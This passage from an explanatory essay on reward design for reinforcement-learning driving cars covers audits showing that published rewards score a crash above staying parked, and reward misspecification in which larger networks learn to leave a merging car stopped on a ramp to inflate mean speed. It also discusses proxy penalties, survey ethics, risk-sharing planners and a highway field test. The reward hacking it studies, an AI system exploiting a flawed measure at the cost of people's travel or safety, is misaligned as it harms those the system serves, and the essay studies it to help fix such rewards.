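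The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group may also care about fair chances. Suppose a fleet must use one of two similar streets each day. Harsanyi's sum gives the same score whether the fleet always uses the first street or chooses by coin toss each morning. Many people would prefer the coin toss because it gives both streets an equal chance of a quiet day. A group with that preference violates independence, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

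### Which views gain and which lose

These results support the first view most. Anyone who accepts the utility axioms for each person and for the group must also accept some weighted sum, and money is an obvious unit for it. But the theorems don't provide a price. Vamplew and colleagues' criticism is strongest when a company fixes the price before training and keeps no separate scores.

For the second view, the kind of limit matters a lot. A limit on average harm violates two axioms, and replacing it with a fixed penalty may produce a car that exceeds the limit. Limits on single actions avoid these problems, which is a good reason to prefer them when the aim is to protect each pedestrian.

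Supporters of the third view can cite Skalse and Abate to argue that they need special algorithms, since no ordinary reward can reproduce a strict ranking. But they have to explain why they reject continuity. Computing a Pareto front requires no such explanation, because nobody commits to a trade-off until they choose a policy from the front.

The fourth view has a problem with its data. Skalse and Abate point out that most programs that learn rewards from people assume the answers come from a scalar Markov reward. If a resident wants cars to pass both crosswalks at the same speed, a program that adds up only delay and risk will treat part of that resident's answers as noise. A vote on the price of a collision fares better than Arrow's theorem might suggest, but the voters may not be the people who cross the street.

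## How driving rewards written as weighted sums fail

A weighted sum can express a sensible trade-off between delay and risk, but published ones often don't. Knox and colleagues collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten in detail. They first had to write to the research teams, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the events that end a drive. They then applied eight checks, two of which compare the scores of whole drives to show how a reward function weighs a crash against not travelling at all.

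### Crash halfway or stay parked

The first comparison is between a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car, so the reward function should give it the higher return.

The reward function published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 fails this test badly. At each step it gives

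$$r=\Delta d+0.05\,\Delta v-0.00002\,\Delta c-2\,\Delta s-2\,\Delta o$$

Each Δ is the change since the last step in metres gained along the route (*d*), speed in km/h (*v*), collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1 (*c*), or the share of the car that overlaps the sidewalk (*s*) or the other lane (*o*). On a 1 km route, a car that speeds up to 60 km/h and crashes halfway gets 500 for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for ending up in the other lane and 0.00002 for being destroyed, which is as much as it gains from a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Its return is about 501, while the parked car's return is 0.

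Knox and colleagues could score nine of the ten rewards in this way (in the tenth paper's task, collisions are impossible):

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
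| City driving along a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the audit prints −515.71, but its own formula gives −2,342, which also fits the result it reports for this reward.)

Seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher score than the parked car. One of the seven comes from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that reward shouldn't be judged by real-world safety standards. The scores depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but other reasonable assumptions would not close most of the gaps between the crash and the parked car.

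In six of the seven rewards, the crash earns 47–50% of what a completed trip earns, so the car loses little more than the reward for the second half of its journey. This loss shrinks as the car nears its destination. On the CARLA route, a crash loses the car about 1,000 points at the start and about 12 points ten metres before the end, though it hurts a pedestrian just as much. This weakens the argument that the loss is enough because a car that maximises its return will still try to arrive.

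Knox and colleagues add up rewards without discounting, but most of the teams discounted rewards in training. Discounting doesn't fix the CARLA reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, the drive that ends in a crash still scores about 160, and the collision penalty, 30 seconds away, is reduced to a twentieth of its already tiny weight.

Newer rewards can fail too. The 2026 Dreamer-SAC reward, set out in the first section, gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 40 for a collision. A car that keeps to the middle of its lane and crashes after more than 40 metres therefore scores higher than a parked car, which scores 0. Li and colleagues tested their cars on a road about three times as long as the training route, and one car drove 952 metres on it, so the training route was probably over 300 metres. On a 300-metre route, such a car would score at least 110 if it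 crashed halfway.

### How many crashes a reward tolerates

Only the junction and crowd rewards pass the first test. For these two, Knox and colleagues work out the indifference point, the collision rate at which driving and not driving score the same. If *p* is the share of trips that end in arrival and the rest end in a crash halfway, the indifference point is where

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{arrival})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

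At that point there are *p*/(1 − *p*) completed trips for every crash. The car that crashes also covers half a trip, so the distance per collision is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)\times\text{trip length}$$

Suppose a reward gives +1 for arriving and −10 for a crash, with no penalty for time. A parked car scores 0, and a car that arrives with probability *p* scores *p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average. The two scores are equal when *p* is 10/11. That is ten completed trips per crash, or one crash per 10.5 trip lengths if crashes happen halfway through a trip on average. A car that crashed on one trip in twelve would therefore score better by driving than by staying parked.

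The junction reward has these two numbers and also subtracts 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A car that stays parked until the 20-second time limit loses 1 point, while a car that crosses in 4 seconds loses only 0.2. The indifference point drops to one crash per 5.6 trip lengths, or 0.11 km per collision on a crossing about 20 metres long. A penalty for delay makes staying parked score worse, so setting off becomes worthwhile at a lower standard of driving.

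The time limit also matters. The same team used a limit of 60 seconds for junctions with a blocked view. If everything else stays the same, the parked car loses 3 points and the indifference point falls to 2.4 trip lengths. Tripling the limit therefore more than doubles the crash rate at which driving still scores as well as staying parked, even though Knox and colleagues suspect that most time limits exist only to keep training manageable.

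The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimated a crash rate for drunk teenage drivers by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes among US drivers aged 16–17 by 37, an estimate of the added risk from a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more. Even the crowd reward would favour a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drunk drivers. The comparison is rough because a simulator counts minor bumps that never reach the police, but unreported bumps could not plausibly account for so large a gap.

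The junction reward's weighting of collisions against delay is just as far from what the crossing example requires. A collision lowers the reward by 11 points, including the lost arrival bonus, and each second of delay lowers it by 0.05, so a collision counts as much as 220 seconds of delay. At the hidden crosswalk, the middle speed scores higher than the fast one only if a collision counts as much as at least 50 million seconds of delay, or about 19 months.

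### The case for low penalties

The usual defence of a small collision penalty is that a large one teaches an untrained car not to drive at all. One variant of Dreamer-SAC learned not to drive with a penalty of only 40.

That case also shows the weakness of the defence. Parking scores better than a beginner that crashes after 10 metres (about −30) but worse than a more skilful car that crashes after 150 metres (about +110). The same penalty is therefore too harsh for the beginner and too lenient for judging the finished car.

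In effect, Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty a learner can cope with depends on how well it already drives, but how much people mind a collision doesn't. So the true reward should reflect the risk tolerance people want on real roads, and the gradually rising penalty they suggest is only a temporary aid to training. Starting from a policy that already drives fairly well is another way to get past the frozen stage.

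The answer is convincing in principle, but it is less certain that it works in practice. The audit includes no training experiments, and Knox and colleagues list a practical demonstration as future work. The variance problem described under the second view also gets worse as the penalty rises.

### Points for looking like a good driver

In 13 of the 19 publications, the designers rewarded behaviour they presumed to be good, in addition to results such as arriving or not crashing. Researchers call this reward shaping. The rewards included bonuses for overtaking and for keeping away from other vehicles, and penalties for changing lanes, leaving the lane centre, not steering straight ahead and having the turn signal on. Two more publications were doubtful cases.

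These hints can do harm. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A penalty for using fuel could also discourage accelerating out of danger, but according to Knox and colleagues it is different because people want to save fuel. If the weight is right, the car burns the fuel whenever that avoids enough danger, and any trade it makes between fuel and safety leaves people better off overall. People don't want fewer lane changes for their own sake, so a car can score better on that term while everything people care about gets worse.

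There are safe ways to give hints. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can add the bonus

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to each step without changing which policies are best. Φ is a score for how promising a situation looks, *s* and *s*′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is high near the lane centre, the car earns points by moving towards the centre and pays them back when it moves away. Without discounting, the bonuses for a whole drive cancel except for the first and last situations, so the car can't collect points by hugging the centre for an hour.

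Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none separated the hints from the true reward or showed that the hints were harmless. Only the racing paper discussed any bad effects. Its cars took poor lines through the bends, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

Mixing hints with results also makes a crash harder to explain. Only three of the eight papers reported the return their cars achieved. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a car that often crashes has failed to maximise its reward or has maximised a bad one.

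### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described their design process tuned their reward by trial and error. This can fit the reward to the particular learning algorithm, simulator and training length the team used. If the team later compares several algorithms, the one it used for tuning has an unfair advantage.

Knox and colleagues accept some adjustments to a reward. A designer who watches a car brake late and frighten its passengers may realise that the reward should include passengers' experience, and then has a good reason to change it. Adjusting hints is also acceptable if they are openly labelled as hints. Knox and colleagues object to a team changing its statement of what it wants because the car has trouble learning it.

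Trial and error does catch spectacular failures. In a well-known example from another field, a program goes round in circles to collect points for progress. Knox and colleagues found nothing like this in the driving papers, probably because any designer who saw it would change the reward. A designer is much less likely to notice that the reward tolerates a crash every kilometre, because watching a few good drives won't reveal it.

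### A wider review

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms of published driving rewards into four groups (safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules) and found problems in all of them.

The simplest safety term subtracts the same amount for every collision, so a scrape at walking pace counts as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The crowd reward avoids this with a penalty of 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5), where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty is 1,500 points at 1 metre per second and 100,500 at 10 metres per second. But a term that penalises only collisions gives a near miss the same score as a careful pass. The review therefore recommends adding a penalty that grows as the time to a possible collision shrinks.

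Progress terms often measure speed or distance travelled, and some of these reward a car for driving away from its destination. Others penalise any departure from a target speed, which designers usually take from the speed limit whatever the weather or traffic. Nine of the reviewed papers left out comfort. Two penalised hard braking, even though a car may need to brake hard to stay safe.

In most of the papers, the reward is a plain sum of its terms. The size of each term acts as its weight, so Abouelazm and colleagues aren't quite right to object that a plain sum weights safety and progress equally. In the junction reward, which is a plain sum, a crash outweighs an arrival ten to one. The main problem with plain sums is that the trade-off is harder to find, because it depends on whether speed is measured in metres per second or km/h.

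The review also describes a car that reaches a blocked road and scores better by crashing into the obstacle than by waiting. The roundabout reward from the audit has the same flaw. It subtracts 1 point for each second the car stands still, to discourage delay, and 10 points for a collision, which ends the drive. If the road stays blocked for the full 50-second time limit, the car loses 50 points by waiting but only 10 by crashing immediately.

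None of the reviewed papers adjusted the reward to the driving context, such as rain or a busy shopping street. Abouelazm and colleagues also think that checks like those in the audit are too laborious to do by hand, and suggest software that searches for dangerous situations automatically. This would help find unintended behaviour, which can occur anywhere in traffic. The two comparisons of whole drives need only a page of arithmetic, so a team has little reason to skip them.

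### The car that never merges

A reward can also measure the wrong thing. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs to control autonomous cars that join a motorway from a ramp, among simulated cars that drive like people. Each program received the speed and position of each car it controlled and of the cars just ahead and behind, and set how hard the controlled cars accelerated.

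In one experiment, the true aim was to keep commute times short and acceleration low, but the reward used the vehicles' mean speed in place of commute time. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the traffic on the motorway. Larger ones learned to stop the merging car on the ramp and leave it there. The mean speed rose because the motorway traffic no longer had to make room. The mean commute time also rose, because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

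A reward for mean speed can favour leaving a car stopped on a ramp over letting it merge, even when the wait increases total travel time. In an invented example, nine cars travel at 30 metres per second while a tenth waits on the ramp, so the mean speed is 27. If the tenth merges and all ten travel at 25, the mean falls to 25 and the reward is lower. Now suppose each car has 1,500 metres to go. If all ten travel at 25, each trip takes 60 seconds, for a total of 600. If the tenth car waits, the other nine take 50 seconds each, or 450 in total. The total for all ten exceeds 600 if the tenth waits more than 100 seconds, even if it then drives at 30. If it waits an hour, the total is 4,100 seconds, but the mean speed during the wait is still 27.

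Mean speed and travel time differ as measures because a stopped car can lower the mean speed of ten cars by at most 3 metres per second, however long it waits, while its travel time can grow without limit.

Pan and colleagues tried four flawed traffic rewards, and with three of them the true reward fell as the networks got larger:

| Flaw in the reward | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? |
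|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | wrong weight | no |
| Penalises lane changes too little | wrong weight | yes |
| Uses mean speed in place of commute time | wrong measure | yes |
| Monitors speed only near the merge | too small an area | yes |

In all three cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. A team that tested the mean-speed reward on a small network would have seen the car merge properly and might have concluded that the reward was sound. Giving the program more precise control over its acceleration had a similar effect to using a larger network. The program scored about the same on the flawed reward and worse on the true one.

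Pan and colleagues also tested three automatic detectors that compare a new policy with one that people already trust. They measured how often each detector gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. For the mean-speed reward, the detectors achieved 53%, 55% and 71%, so two of them were barely better than guessing, even though anyone watching the ramp would spot the failure at once.

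EARS, the preference-based reward learning method described under the fourth view, later recovered a reward based on mean speed almost perfectly in merging traffic. An accurate copy of this reward would still favour stopping the merging car.

### Staying close to ordinary driving

Mean speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally, because faster traffic usually means shorter trips. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its remedy on this observation. It starts from a base policy, which in the merging task imitates human drivers, and calls a measure a proxy if it correlates with the true reward while the base policy drives. A car trained on the proxy is reward hacking if it does worse on the true reward than the base policy does.

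Mean speed fits this definition. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between mean speed and the true reward, but they compared whole runs of their own learned policies. The two findings are compatible, since mean speed can track the true reward for human drivers but not for a program that has learned to park on the ramp.

The remedy is to penalise the car for getting into situations that are rare under the base policy. Training maximises

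$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

The first term is the expected return on the proxy. Here μ is how often a policy is in situation *s* and takes action *a*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose human drivers are stopped on the ramp 0.1% of the time. A policy that doubles this has a χ² of about 0.001, while one that is stopped there half the time has a χ² of about 249. The penalty uses the square root of χ², so it is about 500 times larger for the second policy. The car can therefore drive a little differently from people with almost no penalty, but it can't make a habit of something people rarely do.

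Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the gain on the proxy is larger than a penalty of this form, the true reward must have improved as well. The required strength depends on the correlation *r* between proxy and true reward and on σ, the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy:

$$\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The better the proxy, the weaker the penalty can be.

In the merging task, the true reward was the total commute time of all vehicles with a minus sign, so values closer to zero are better:

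| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Mean speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Base policy, no training on speed | −2.28 |
| Mean speed, penalty on unusual actions | −1.33 |
| Mean speed, penalty on unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Commute time itself | −0.93 |

Training on mean speed alone made the result 25 times worse than human-like driving. Adding the new penalty achieved 84% of the improvement over human-like driving that came from training on the true reward. A simpler penalty, which only compares the actions a policy takes in each situation, achieved 70%. Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty. Most of the benefit in this task came from having a penalty at all.

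These are median results at each method's best penalty strength. Choosing that strength required the true reward, as does calculating *r*, but a designer who could measure it this well would have less need of a proxy. The theorem is still useful to someone who can estimate the correlation from a modest sample of ordinary driving.

A more serious problem for the trade-off between delay and risk is that the method suits measures of traffic flow better than measures of danger. It assumes that ordinary driving is a good baseline to stay close to. If most people pass the hidden crosswalk at the fast speed, the method penalizes a car that slows down. Collisions are also so rare that a proxy can correlate closely with the true reward over thousands of hours of human driving and still be wrong about crashes.

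### What better weights would cure

Raising the collision weight would fix the failures in the crash-or-parked test. If arriving earns +1 and time carries no penalty, the collision penalty equals the number of completed trips required per crash, so a designer can choose the standard directly. The audit's figures imply very roughly 75,000 km per collision for a sober driver aged 16–17. If each trip is 1 km long, the penalty would have to be about 75,000 instead of 10 to match that driver. Few programs could learn with such a large penalty from the start, so the designer would need to raise it gradually, as Knox and colleagues suggest, or begin with a good policy.

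Better weights would also fix the merging reward that penalised lane changes too little, and would stop the car at the blocked roundabout from crashing to save time. Designers can set a harmful hint's weight to zero, though the car may then learn more slowly.

Mean speed is a poor proxy for commute time, whatever its weight. If speed is the only term, multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change how the reward ranks policies. Adding a penalty for acceleration could make matters worse, since the car parked on the ramp doesn't accelerate and nobody has to brake for it. The designer has to measure travel time, including that of anyone stuck on the ramp. Changing the weights also can't fix a reward that measures speed only near the merge, which leaves out delays elsewhere, or a flat collision penalty, which is the same for a scrape and a death.

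Expressing everything in money, as the first view proposes, supplies weights but doesn't check whether they are applied to the right measures. A team that priced mean speed perfectly would still leave a passenger stuck on the ramp. It therefore makes sense to test the measures before arguing about the prices, and to use the most capable learner available, because the fault in the merging task appeared only with the larger networks.

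## Whose time and whose risk are counted

A designer who measures the right things still has to decide whose seconds and whose injuries go into the sum. At the crossing, that decision alone can change the car's speed. The table keeps time at $20 an hour and a collision at $1 million throughout:

| Who counts | Fast | Middle | Slow | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant only | $0.00 | $0.02 | $0.06 | Fast |
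| Pedestrian only | $0.10 | $0.04 | $0.02 | Slow |
| Occupant and pedestrian | $0.10 | $0.06 | $0.08 | Middle |
| Both, and the occupants of five cars behind | $0.10 | $0.14 | $0.35 | Fast |

As under the first view, a car that serves only its occupant takes the fast speed, and counting the pedestrian too brings it down to the middle one. But if five more cars with one occupant each are queuing behind, slowing to the middle speed delays six people by three seconds each, which costs 10 cents in total and removes only 6 cents' worth of danger. Three cars behind are enough to make the fast speed the cheapest. Counting more people can therefore favour either speed or caution, depending on whether they stand to lose time or to get hurt.

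The last row assumes that the five cars endanger nobody at the crosswalk, for instance because they turn off just before it. If they instead follow the first car past the van at the same speed and are just as dangerous, every cost is six times the cost for one car and its pedestrian. The totals become $0.60, $0.34 and $0.45, and the middle speed again has the lowest total. In that case, a designer who counts the queue's lost time but not the danger it poses will choose the wrong speed.

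Even with the right answer, some people will object to the result. The person behind the van faces two and a half times the risk because several strangers are in a hurry, though none of them would lose more than three seconds. The first view would allow this, while the second would prevent it by setting a limit on each pass.

### What people want from other people's cars

People may hold inconsistent views about who should count. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys, each of between 182 and 451 US residents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents. The questions described crashes in which somebody was certain to die, such as one in which a car could either hit ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

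In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice the one passenger than to kill the ten pedestrians. Their median answer for how cars should be programmed was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths). The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

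The answers changed when people thought about buying a car. The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with a family member, then rate how likely they were to buy a car that protects its passengers and one that minimises deaths, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for the first and 19 for the second. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming the car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points both for morality and as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

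Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Most people agree on the best arrangement for everybody, but each is tempted to leave it to the others. The usual remedy is a law, but their respondents didn't want one. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying an autonomous vehicle was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

They worry that a law could cause more deaths than it prevents by putting buyers off. An invented example shows why this is plausible. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, a full fleet of self-protective cars would cause 500, and a fleet that sacrifices its passengers when necessary would cause 490. If the law delays the switch by one year, 500 more people die, and saving 10 lives a year takes 50 years to make up for them. The rarer the dilemmas are, the fewer lives the law saves each year and the longer it takes to make up for the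 delay.

The surveys are limited evidence because Mechanical Turk workers don't necessarily represent the US population, hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car in 2015, and respondents could say they would buy a car without spending any money. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that the attitudes might not last. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had people choose whom to spare while in a virtual car, and some choices involved sacrificing their own virtual life. Participants generally spared the larger number. This supports the surveys' finding about morality, but the study didn't test the dilemma the surveys found, because nobody had to choose a car to buy.

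A bigger gap is that the surveys don't cover ordinary driving. Every outcome was certain, as Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody had to weigh delay against a small risk. A passenger whose car passes twenty hidden crosswalks a day at the middle speed instead of the fast one loses a minute a day, or about six hours a year. In return, the car's yearly chance of hitting somebody falls by about 1 in 2,300. People who refuse to die for ten strangers might well accept that delay, or they might switch to a faster taxi without thinking of it as a moral choice, and we can't infer from the surveys which they would do.

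### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the same worry, that manufacturers will build cars which protect their buyers at the expense of cyclists and pedestrians. Their planner repeats four steps at every moment of a drive:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user nearby.
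2. It sorts the paths into levels. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk for anyone drops below the valid ones.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best level that still has any.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step and starts again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the harm estimate to US crash data, using the probability of a serious injury. It depends largely on how much a collision changes a road user's speed, which for road user A is

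$$\Delta v_A=u\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

where *m* is mass, B is the other road user, and *u* is how fast the two are moving relative to each other, which depends on their speeds and the angle of the collision. If a 1,500-kilogram car at 10 metres per second hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by less than 0.5. A planner that minimises only its own passengers' risk therefore has almost no reason to avoid pedestrians. The estimate leaves out age, sex and damage to property.

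For valid paths, the total cost adds up risk, comfort and mobility, which means reaching the destination quickly. If no path is valid, only risk counts. The risk part is

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

where each *w* is a weight. (In the published formula the last term repeats *J*B, but the text makes clear that it should be *J*R.)

| Term | Principle | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
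| *J*B | minimise overall risk | average risk of all road users |
| *J*E | treat people equally | average difference in risk between two road users |
| *J*M | protect the worst-off | greatest harm that any possible collision would do, however unlikely |
| *J*R | responsibility | risk to road users who helped to create the danger, which then counts for less |

The fifth principle is the maximum acceptable risk. For instance, it can prevent the car from overtaking a cyclist when the car could stay behind at a lower risk.

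The third term does not include probability, so on its own it would let a one-in-a-billion crash dominate the choice. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore raise the harm to a power. With a power of 10, a harm of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.001, while a harm of 1 stays at 1.

Responsibility depends partly on whether someone breaks traffic rules. A pedestrian who jumps in front of cars for fun, knowing that they will stop, gets less protection than one who crosses legally. Drivers of heavy vehicles always bear a small share of responsibility because of the danger they bring to the road. A car that runs into the one ahead is also assigned a small share. The planner can't tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing an attacker, a limitation that Geisslinger and colleagues accept.

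The published formula for *J*R also has a mistake. It adds up the discounts without dividing by the number of road users, whereas *J*B is an average. With two road users, a person who is 60% responsible adds half of their risk to the cost through *J*B but subtracts 60% of it through *J*R. The car would then score better by putting that person in more danger, which the design is meant to prevent. Dividing the discount by the number of road users fixes this.

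A planner that gives weight to equality of risk can choose a path that is worse for somebody and better for nobody, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose one path gives the pedestrian a risk of 6 in 100 million and the occupant a risk of 1 in 100 million, and another gives both a risk of 6 in 100 million. In units of 1 in 100 million, the average risk is 3.5 on the first path and 6 on the second, and the difference between the two people's risks is 5 on the first and 0 on the second. With equal weights on the average and the difference, the totals are 8.5 and 6, so the planner takes the second path if nothing else differs. This can happen whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk. A designer could avoid it by giving equality a smaller weight, or by first discarding any path that is worse for somebody and better for nobody than another available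 path.

The simulations used equal weights. Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 scenarios, some from recordings of real traffic and others deliberately dangerous. They compared their planner with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. The responsibility term played no part because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

The evaluation compared the 100 highest risks for each group. The ethical planner gave the car about the same risk as the selfish planner, and gave others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants because they have no bodywork around them. The accidents supported the result less clearly, since harm to other road users was similar under both planners. The paper attributes this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of accidents.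 The evaluation didn't measure travel time, so it doesn't show how much delay the fairer distribution caused.

Mobility in this planner means the car's own progress. The planner has no separate term for the progress of five people queuing behind, although it counts all of them when it averages risk. The paper describing the planner doesn't recommend any weights and would leave them to a social consensus. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimising the car's own risk and minimising the risk of any other road user. That would at least let engineers see how the path changes depending on whose risk is minimised, before anyone argues about weights.

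### Rewards that include other people's outcomes

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much a person cares about others' outcomes compared with their own. They often express it as an angle θ:

$$U=\cos\theta\; U_{\text{own}}+\sin\theta\; U_{\text{other}}$$

At 0° only the person's own outcome counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. A negative angle describes someone who likes to see others do badly. A designer can use the same formula as a reward, and can estimate a human driver's angle from how readily that driver lets others in.

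If the occupant's delay at the crossing is the car's own outcome and the pedestrian's danger is the other outcome, the car takes the fast speed up to an angle θ of about 15.5°, the middle speed from there to about 63°, and the slow speed above that. Changing the angle has the same effect as changing the price of a collision, because it multiplies the $1 million by the tangent of θ.

The angle sets how much weight the car gives to others, but it doesn't determine who counts as "other". If "other" also includes the five people queuing behind, the car takes the fast speed at every angle from 0° to 90°. Slowing to the middle speed would cost the others 8.3 cents in time and save them 6 cents in danger, so even a perfectly altruistic car doesn't slow down.

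RouteRL, a program for simulating how cars choose routes, splits the others into groups. According to the Coexistence Project, which documents it, simulated human drivers care only about their own travel time. The reward of an automated vehicle weighs four travel times, its own and three averages:

$$r=-(\varphi_1T_{\text{own}}+\varphi_2T_{\text{group}}+\varphi_3T_{\text{other}}+\varphi_4T_{\text{all}})$$

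The group consists of the automated vehicles, the others are the human drivers, and the last average covers everybody. Six sets of weights define six kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Own | Own group | Other group | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Social | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Altruistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Collaborative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
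| Malicious | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The collaborative setting deserves the most attention if a single company runs thousands of taxis. The company's cars would help each other and give no weight to human drivers' time, which could suit the company very well.

"Social" is also less generous than it sounds, because it uses the average travel time. Suppose 1,000 people are on the road, and a detour would add 2 minutes to one car's trip but save 500 others a minute each. The net saving is 498 minutes, which lowers the average by about half a minute. The social car gives its own time and the average equal weight, so by taking the detour it would lose 1 point for its own time and gain about a quarter of a point for the average. It stays on the direct route, while the altruistic car takes the detour. A car would count each stranger's minute as much as its own if its reward used total travel time instead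 of combining its own time with the average.

None of the six settings includes danger, so a car that is altruistic in this sense will take the quickest route for everybody even if it runs past a school.

### A hundred cars on a Tennessee highway

Counting other drivers has also been tested on a public road. In dense traffic, one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and a stop-and-go wave travels backwards through the queue, even without an accident or roadworks. A few cars that drive smoothly can absorb the wave. In an early experiment on a circular track with 21 drivers, one controlled car cut fuel consumption by 20–40%.

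*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a consortium called CIRCLES tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022 with 100 cars from Nissan, Toyota and Cadillac. A central program used live traffic data to suggest target speeds, and software in each car controlled its speed and following distance, partly by adjusting the factory cruise control. According to *CIRCLES*, the US Department of Energy's record of the project, the aim was to reduce fuel consumption for all vehicles in traffic by controlling a small share of them.

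One of the controllers was trained with reinforcement learning, and the first two versions of its reward worked badly because they counted only the car itself. The first version penalised the car's own fuel use and acceleration. In simulation, cars left huge gaps and even crashed, because crashing stopped further penalties. The second version penalised gaps that were too small or too large, but cars kept crashing, and total fuel use in traffic didn't fall even when a car saved fuel.

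In the third version, the team counted the fuel used by the controlled car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy rose by 20% for all the traffic and 27% for the controlled car. The team also made the program look further ahead and gave it the recent speeds of the car in front, so counting the other cars' fuel may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, counting it evidently didn't require the controlled car to sacrifice its own fuel economy.

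The reward of the final version was

$$r_t=1-c_1a_t^2-c_2\,(v_t-v_t^{\text{plan}})^2-\frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_t^i-c_4P_t$$

Here *a* is the car's acceleration, *v* its speed and *v*plan the speed the central program suggests. *E* is the fuel use of each of the *n* cars in the group, and *P* is 1 when the gap ahead is too small or too large and 0 otherwise. The *c*'s are weights. The simulator supplies the other cars' fuel use during training, so a car on the road doesn't need to measure it. No term covers collisions. The team left safety to fixed rules and to the cars' own cruise control, much as supporters of the second view recommend.

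Nor does any term measure travel time, and the team had to deal with the consequences. The cheapest way to save fuel is to stop, so the reward needed the gap penalty to keep the cars moving. A controller for congested traffic also turned out to be a poor one for open road. Using simulations with 4% controlled cars, the team compared traffic with and without control:

| Traffic and controller | Fuel economy | Vehicles getting through | Average speed |
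|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, final controller | +3% | +15% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave, final controller | +21% | +2% | −2% |
| Free-flowing, final controller | 0% | +2% | 0% |
| Free-flowing, congestion controller alone | +34% | +2% | −28% |

On an open road, the congestion controller would have raised miles per gallon by a third by making everyone drive more than a quarter slower. The team chose to switch to a second controller above 60 miles per hour, giving up that fuel saving to protect drivers' time. As supporters of the third view would like, engineers made this decision after looking at the results, not through a weight in the reward.

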